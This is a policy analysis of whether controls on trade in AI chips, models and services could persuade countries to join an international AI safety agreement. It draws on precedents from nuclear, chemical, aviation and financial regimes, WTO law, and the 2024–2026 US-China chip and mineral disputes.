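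Suppliers sometimes used a sale to bring a country into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea was seeking foreign reactors and loans when Canada and the United States pressed it to ratify, which it did in April 1975. However, South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, and the United States had to apply more pressure to make it give up a plant for extracting plutonium. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined in the 1990s, mostly after political changes at home. Almost every country is now a member, but it is hard to say how many joined for the trade.

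In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, an important customer, from its strictest condition. The United States, which had decided in 2005 that it wanted India as a strategic partner, persuaded the group to do so. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected but gave way. India promised to put its civilian reactors under inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, but it did not have to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty or give up its weapons.

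By 2008 the cut-off had left India's nuclear power stations running well below capacity for lack of uranium, but it had not stopped India from building and testing nuclear weapons. The exemption weakened the rule for other countries. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and China agreed to build more reactors there, claiming that an older deal covered them. Members of an AI agreement could face similar pressure to exempt a large outside country if it became valuable as an ally or a customer, and countries that expect an exemption have less reason to join.

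### Chemicals and Cold War technology

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, forbids members to trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. Since 2000 it has also forbidden trade with them in a second class of chemicals that has some industrial uses. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed outside the treaty, and lobbied for it. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it came into force. The trade rules thus helped bring in the United States by giving its companies a reason to support membership, but they did not bring in Egypt, Israel or North Korea. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes.

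CoCom, a committee of the United States and its allies, restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Its record shows how hard it is to keep suppliers to shared restrictions. Every member could veto exceptions, and allies that sold strategic goods to the Soviet Union risked losing aid under American law. Even so, in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling machines and controls that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers, and the sale came to light only years later. CoCom offered the Soviet Union no terms for joining, so its record cannot show whether trade penalties persuade countries to join.

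CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is weaker. Each member makes its own export decisions, and none can veto another's. Changes to the common control lists require every member's agreement, so Russia, which is a member, has been able to block them. In 2024 the United States and several partners adopted matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. Many countries joined Wassenaar because membership required little of them, so its size is not a good measure of its success.

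### Ratings for aviation and banking

Some of the most effective pressure has involved no treaty penalty. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has rated other countries' aviation regulators. If a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. Like IAIO certification, the rating applies to regulators instead of companies.

India failed in January 2014, hired more safety inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. Mexico failed in May 2021, changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. Thailand failed in December 2015 and did not regain its rating until April 2025. Thai Airways had stopped flying to the United States shortly before the downgrade, so the country had much less to lose. These three cases fit the theory but are too few to confirm it. The threat of a downgrade is also credible, because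 it does the United States little harm and spares its airlines some competition.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Between 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. By October 2006 all of them had made enough changes to leave the list. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that being on a later version of the list cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its annual output.

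Banks cause much of this damage on their own initiative, because dealing with a listed country means more checks and legal risk. Governments so do not have to agree on a new sanction every time, which removes much of the temptation to cheat. Cloud companies and insurers might react similarly if an AI agency published a list of countries with weak safety rules.

The Task Force has been less successful at getting countries to apply the laws than to pass them. In 2022 it concluded that most countries had suitable rules but that many were not using them effectively. North Korea has been under the Task Force's strongest warning since 2011, but it has little foreign banking left to lose. An AI certificate could likewise lead countries that want access to chips to pass well-written laws without much change in what their regulators do.

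### What a comparison of many treaties can show

A review of individual treaties can favour the ones that worked. To avoid this, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies of treaties' effects for *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* and statistically combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed able to make these other treaties more effective.

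*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* takes this to cast doubt on any treaty without enforcement. The review does not show that trade penalties work, however. Its main finding is about treaties whose subject is trade, such as agreements to lower tariffs. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains why these are easier to enforce. Each country lowers its tariffs in return for lower tariffs elsewhere, so if one breaks the agreement, the others can raise their tariffs again. An AI safety agreement cannot be enforced this way, because if one country trains a dangerous model, the others cannot sensibly respond by training one too.

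The finding on enforcement is more relevant to the question, but it combines many kinds of enforcement. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a 2016 research plan that appears to have led to the review, gives legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples. We cannot infer the effect of closing a market from an average over all of these. Treaties with strong enforcement may also differ in other ways, for instance because governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply.

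In earlier work that Nordhaus cites, Barrett reviewed existing treaties and found very few that made countries contribute much more to a global good than they otherwise would have. Those few used penalties from outside the treaty's subject, such as trade restrictions. This suggests that such penalties may be necessary, but it can't show that they are sufficient. Because there are so few successes, the conclusion also depends heavily on the Montreal Protocol.

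### How AI compares

The table sets out the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol to succeed, and how far AI meets them.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | AI chips | AI models | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes make complying cheap | Yes, and some saved money | For civilian work, because tracked chips run as fast as others | For most business uses, but not for a state that wants its own frontier model | Mostly, though members' services may cost more |
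| Few producers | Yes | Yes, at present | Few can train one, but anyone can copy published weights | No, many companies can run a model |
| Inspectors can detect the goods | Yes, except goods merely made with CFCs | In large numbers, but not a few hidden servers | Exact copies, and altered ones if they can examine the file | When sold openly, but often not inside other products |
| Payments to poorer states | Yes, through the Multilateral Fund | Possible, as chips or money, but no fund exists | Of little use where the weights are free | Possible, as subsidised access |
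| Members gain by shutting outsiders out | Yes, it protected their industries | No, chip sellers lose revenue | Competing developers gain and users lose | Competing suppliers gain and users lose |

Chips come closest to the ozone case because they are physical goods with few makers, and a country that joins can do nearly all its ordinary computing on chips that inspectors can track. The main difference is that restricting trade would cost chip makers sales. CFC makers could sell a substitute to the same customers, but Nvidia has nothing else to sell to a country outside the agreement. Chip companies will therefore keep asking for exceptions, and some governments are likely to be receptive when the customer is large.

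Services only partly meet the conditions. An import ban would give members' own AI companies more customers, which would make the threat more believable. But members' other businesses would pay more, and the ban would be hard to enforce. Closed models are somewhat easier to control, but once a developer has published a model's weights, restricting trade in that model has almost no effect, and members can only threaten the developer's country with the loss of something else, such as chips.

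Governments could supply the missing payments more easily than the other conditions. The Multilateral Fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007, about 16 years after it began. The chips in the earlier example of sharing computing power with 100 poorer countries would cost less than that. Sharing them could make joining worthwhile for countries that mainly want computing power, as the Fund did for countries that mainly wanted affordable refrigerators. A state that wants the most powerful AI for its armed forces would give up much more by joining, and under the treaties described here, no state gave up such an ambition in return for trade or money alone.

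## How excluded states respond

China, the main country shut out of the chip trade, has responded with a legal complaint and its own embargoes. European governments have much better access to American AI, but since June 2026 several have doubted that this access will last. An agreement that offers trade in return for safety rules would have to overcome both reactions.

### What trade law allows

Under Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods, members may tax imports and exports but may not ban them or limit their quantity by quotas, licences or similar means. A ban on exporting chips to China breaks this rule unless an exception covers it. China can also argue that allowing sales of the same chips to Japan breaks Article I, which requires members to treat one another alike. A ban on importing goods made with uncertified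 AI would face the same objections.

Services fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has no equivalent general ban. Each member lists the sectors it will open to foreigners. In 2005 the WTO's judges treated an American ban on foreign gambling websites as a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. Canada would therefore have to check its promises on computer services before banning a Chinese developer's online model. Trager and colleagues assume that trade law covers AI, following WTO rulings on other new technologies, but note that lawyers still debate this.

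GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV allow restrictions that are necessary to protect human life or health. To decide what is necessary, WTO judges weigh four things:

1. the importance of the aim
2. how much the measure contributes to it
3. how much trade it restricts
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues expect AI trade restrictions to pass this test if they effectively reduce the risk. An import ban would find that condition hard to meet. Forbidding a Canadian company to use model weights that anyone can download does little to stop a terrorist, and China could propose a less restrictive alternative in the EU's AI Act, under which products from every country are tested. A chip export ban contributes more, since chips cannot be downloaded. But China could propose alternatives to that ban too, such as buying chips with location checks or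 renting computing power under inspection.

The restriction must also not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions, or disguise protectionism. The closest precedent for certifying countries is a dispute about shrimp. The United States refused shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, accepted the aim under an exception for exhaustible natural resources but rejected the way the United States had pursued it. The United States had demanded essentially its own rules from everyone, given some countries around the Caribbean three years to comply but the complainants four months, and refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if they were caught with turtle-safe nets. It then agreed to accept other equally effective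 methods and made a serious effort to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

An IAIO that any country could join on equal terms would probably have a reasonable defence, though the life-and-health exception is stricter than the one for natural resources. Belfield's agency of American allies would be in a weaker position, especially if it refused to assess China. Trager and colleagues also suggest that the IAIO could write international standards, since the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade favours product rules based on them. Open membership matters here too, because in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels the Appellate Body held that a group countries could join only by invitation was not an international standards body.

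The security exceptions, GATT Article XXI and GATS Article XIV *bis*, set much weaker fairness requirements. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear material, arms or supplies for armed forces, or if it is taken during a war or another emergency in international relations.

Governments long disagreed about whether the WTO could review a state's claim that a trade restriction protects its security. The first ruling came in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued, with American support, that the panel had no power to review its claim. The panel disagreed, holding that panels decide whether an emergency exists, while the state decides what response is necessary, provided that it acts in good faith and the measure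 could plausibly protect the interest it names. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the United States over its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency serious enough to justify them.

BIS's aim of keeping chips from the Chinese military fits Article XXI's clause on supplies for armed forces fairly well. The clause covers goods supplied "directly or indirectly", and panels have barely tested how broadly that phrase applies. An embargo that also blocked sales to hospitals and online shops would test it. Members of a safety agreement that shut out Brazil for lax regulation would find it harder to invoke Article XXI, since Brazil is not a military rival of any country. They could instead rely on a UN Security Council resolution, because the article also covers obligations under the UN Charter,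 but China, Russia and the United States could each veto one.

An embargo on a military rival is easier to defend legally than a ban justified by safety, but it gives the rival no way to qualify. Governments that want to use trade law's general exceptions have to give excluded states a fair chance to join.

### What a ruling is worth

On 12 December 2022, two months after the first controls on AI chips, China asked for consultations at the WTO, the compulsory first step in a dispute. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security. China did not ask for a panel in the two years that followed.

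China would have gained little by winning its complaint at the World Trade Organization. The organization's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling has no legal force while the appeal is pending. The United States appealed the rulings on its steel tariffs in this way in January 2023.

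American allies are more exposed than the United States to a legal challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU and Japan have joined China and others in a substitute system that settles WTO appeals by arbitration, so a Chinese case against the Dutch or Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment could end in a binding award. If the Netherlands or Japan lost and did not comply, China could lawfully retaliate against its trade. Washington needs both governments' cooperation to keep the equipment out of China.

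### Minerals for chips

China has gained more by withholding minerals than by litigating. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls on chipmaking equipment, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in radar, fast electronics and infrared cameras. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to the Uruguayan news report *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto* (Caras y Caretas, 2026). *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites American government estimates that China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony.

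In 2014 the United States, the EU and Japan won a WTO case, also based on Article XI, against earlier Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets. China now defends its mineral controls on security grounds, much as the United States defends its chip controls.

During 2025 the two governments began to trade one set of controls for the other.

| Date | American move | Chinese move |
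|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chips, memory and equipment | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US |
| April–May 2025 | New tariffs; H20 sales blocked; chip-design software restricted | Licences required for seven rare earths |
| June–July 2025 | Software released; H20 licences promised | Faster licences for rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Entity List rules extended to listed companies' subsidiaries | Much wider rare-earth controls |
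| November 2025 | Subsidiary rule suspended for a year | Wider rare-earth controls and the minerals ban suspended for about a year |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access | Suspension of the minerals ban extended by two months |

China modelled its October 2025 rules on the American ones. A foreign product would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, and Beijing would have reviewed sales for the most advanced chips case by case. Trump and Xi agreed to suspend these rules and the American rule on subsidiaries when they met in South Korea that month, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* (2025), a Greek report citing the Financial Times. One analyst in Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* thought the outcome vindicated a Chinese policy of "never striking first but always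 striking back".

American officials were fairly open about using the restrictions to bargain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2025 that the block on the H20 chip had been a negotiating tool in the trade talks. The next month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China, according to Sky News Arabia (2025). Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent.

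The cost to the countries that restricted chips is hard to calculate. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent. Some minerals also reached the United States despite the ban, just as some chips get past the chip controls. Reuters reported in July 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were arriving through Thailand and Mexico.

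China's controls on rare-earth exports did more visible damage. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May 2025 for lack of magnets. But China imposed those controls in reply to tariffs, so chip policy was not the main cause. bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) says rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level in November 2026, a year into the truce. Finding other suppliers is also expensive. Macron said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026) that G7 leaders and their partners agreed at their June 2026 summit on 195 projects worth €64 billion to reduce dependence on a few sources of critical minerals.

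Retaliation also makes an agreement harder to start. In the earlier invented example of 20 states, ten members were enough to attract another if each member lost 0.2 units for every outsider it shut out. If retaliation raises that loss to 0.5 units, it takes 13 members to attract another. A large outsider can make things worse by singling out one member, as China did when it banned exports of minerals to the United States alone.

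### The truce in November 2026

The rule on remote access strained the truce. Washington issued it on 16 November, as Trump began his trip to meet Xi in Shenzhen, bdnews24 (2026) reported. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that when the leaders met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI chips.

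Five days later, Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to American military users stays in force, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing requirements also remain. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China badly needs to stop the spiral of new export controls and sees Trump as its "best option" for doing so.

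The threat of retaliation therefore did not prevent the new rule, and the rule ended neither the truce nor talks on AI safety. The September summit had produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for more cooperation to keep AI under human control. This is evidence against the claim that chip controls make it impossible to discuss safety with China. But the discussions have not linked chip controls to safety. When Washington relaxed a chip rule, it received minerals or money in return and did not ask China to regulate its AI developers.

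### Whether the offer of access is believable

A country that adopts safety rules in exchange for chips pays first and receives the benefit over many years. Suppose regulating its developers and data centres costs it 3 units at the start, and each year of access to chips is worth 1 unit. Five certain years are worth 5 units, so it complies. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the supplier ends access for good, the expected value is

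0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.7

which still covers the cost. At 20 per cent a year it falls to 2.7, and the country stays out.

The country must also believe it will get no chips if it refuses. If it expects chips worth 1 unit anyway, as part of some trade deal, complying gains it only 2.7 units even at the lower risk. Trump weakened that belief during the Shenzhen trip. According to CNA, he suggested on Fox News that the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A Chinese official who believed him could wait for those chips instead of complying.

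American policy since January 2025 gives other governments good reason to assume a high risk of losing access. Within two years, the US government issued the AI Diffusion Rule and dropped it, blocked sales of the H20 chip and then promised licences, extended the Entity List rules to subsidiaries and suspended the change, and cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models before restoring access. Chatham House calls recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts think erratic decisions about access are undermining American efforts to sell AI abroad.

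Some changes to the rules are unavoidable because any definition of a powerful chip will go out of date, and an international agency would have to revise its thresholds too. The larger problem for an excluded state is that many of the changes followed trade talks or politics in Washington, so the state could not have prevented them by regulating AI well.

The dispute over Megaspeed made this public. On 13 November 2026 Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to add the company to an export control list, but that the Commerce Department "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The Irish Times' *Bessent points finger at Lutnick as Nvidia row ignites Washington blame game* (2026) reports that he thought the government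 already had the powers it needed and had failed to use them. Fakti.bg's *The Nvidia Scandal Shakes the Trump Administration*, citing Axios, says that Trump had approved action against suspected diverters at least three times that year. The White House said Trump still had full confidence in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The remote-access rule came out three days after Bessent's remarks.

Bessent also said Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. Yet BIS's January policy allowed case-by-case sales of the more capable H200. If two departments describe the limit differently, a foreign government can hardly know what it must do to get chips, or which chips it would get.

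### Europe and the American "switch"

France is a US ally and faces no embargo, but President Macron warned at the G7 in June 2026, after Washington's order to Anthropic, that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron had no objection to non-proliferation. He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous and wanted to keep them from authoritarian governments. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he criticised the order as "strictly nationalist" and asked democracies to set common standards. G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

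European governments have also started to pay for alternatives. In July the European Commission offered €10 billion of public money towards up to seven large AI data centres, according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026). In *Dependance Day*, France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, told companies and public bodies to consider the risk of a cut-off before committing to American suppliers.

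Replacing American services can be expensive. Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) quotes a manager at the consulting firm Capgemini as saying that European cloud services can cost up to 40 per cent more. A company that spends €1 million a year on an American service would then pay up to €400,000 extra. Switching would still make financial sense if, for example, the company saw a 10 per cent chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it €4 million. Few companies would have thought the risk that high before June 2026.

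So far the distrust has changed what European governments say more than whom they depend on. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, reports that the order arrived just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, which it still joined. On 1 December Macron said he wanted a European option for every key part of the supply chain, according to a Serbian report, Kurir's *ŽELIM DA ŽIVIM U SVETU U KOJEM NE ZAVISIM NI OD KOGA*. He had also helped to arrange a deal between the French developer Mistral, Nvidia's head and several French companies to build AI infrastructure across Europe. Europeans are likely to stay in American arrangements while they have no other source of comparable chips, so their staying is weak evidence of trust.

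### A certificate instead of a licence

Supporters of conditional access can accept all of this and still argue that it counts against licences issued by one government, not against a treaty. Lutnick said in November 2025 that the decision on selling H200 chips to China "sits right on the desk of Donald Trump" (Combs, 2025, *Trump to decide if China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip*). Under a treaty, an independent agency would judge each country against published criteria. If it refused a certificate, it would have to name a fault that the country could correct, and no member could trade the certificate for concessions on soybeans or gallium.

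The United States alone runs the aviation ratings, but it uses published international standards, and India regained its rating by meeting them. This suggests that clear criteria may matter more than the number of governments in charge. However, the United States has much less at stake in another country's flights than in China's supply of chips.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a discouraging precedent. It set detailed limits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to them. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Supporters of a treaty can answer that the Iran deal was a political commitment that the US Senate never approved, so a president could leave it easily. A ratified treaty would be harder to abandon, but also much harder to conclude, because it would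 need the Senate's approval. Even then, the body certifying compliance would not control the supply of chips, so a supplier could recognise a country's certificate and still refuse to sell, citing the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT.

Members could reduce that risk by providing part of the benefit in advance. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that meet its conditions and lose their normal supply for political reasons. Stored chips would soon be out of date, so members could instead set aside computing power in several countries' data centres and let the agency allocate it. A certified country cut off by the United States could then keep using data centres in Japan or France. This would protect it if one supplier withdrew access, but not if all of them did so together.

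If outsiders find such a promise more believable, certified countries are likely to sign longer contracts with foreign suppliers and spend less on domestic alternatives. The "trusted partners" scheme could provide early evidence if the G7 publishes the conditions for joining and partners keep their access the next time Washington restricts a model. Existing American policy will be tested in early 2027, when the truce and the mineral suspension expire shortly before data-centre operators need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers. If Washington softens that requirement in exchange for minerals, other governments will conclude that having something to withhold is a better way to get chips than regulating AI well.

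A treaty's hardest test would come when the certifier approved a country that the United States wanted to refuse. If that country received its chips on time, and kept receiving them after the next American election, other excluded states would have a reason to comply.
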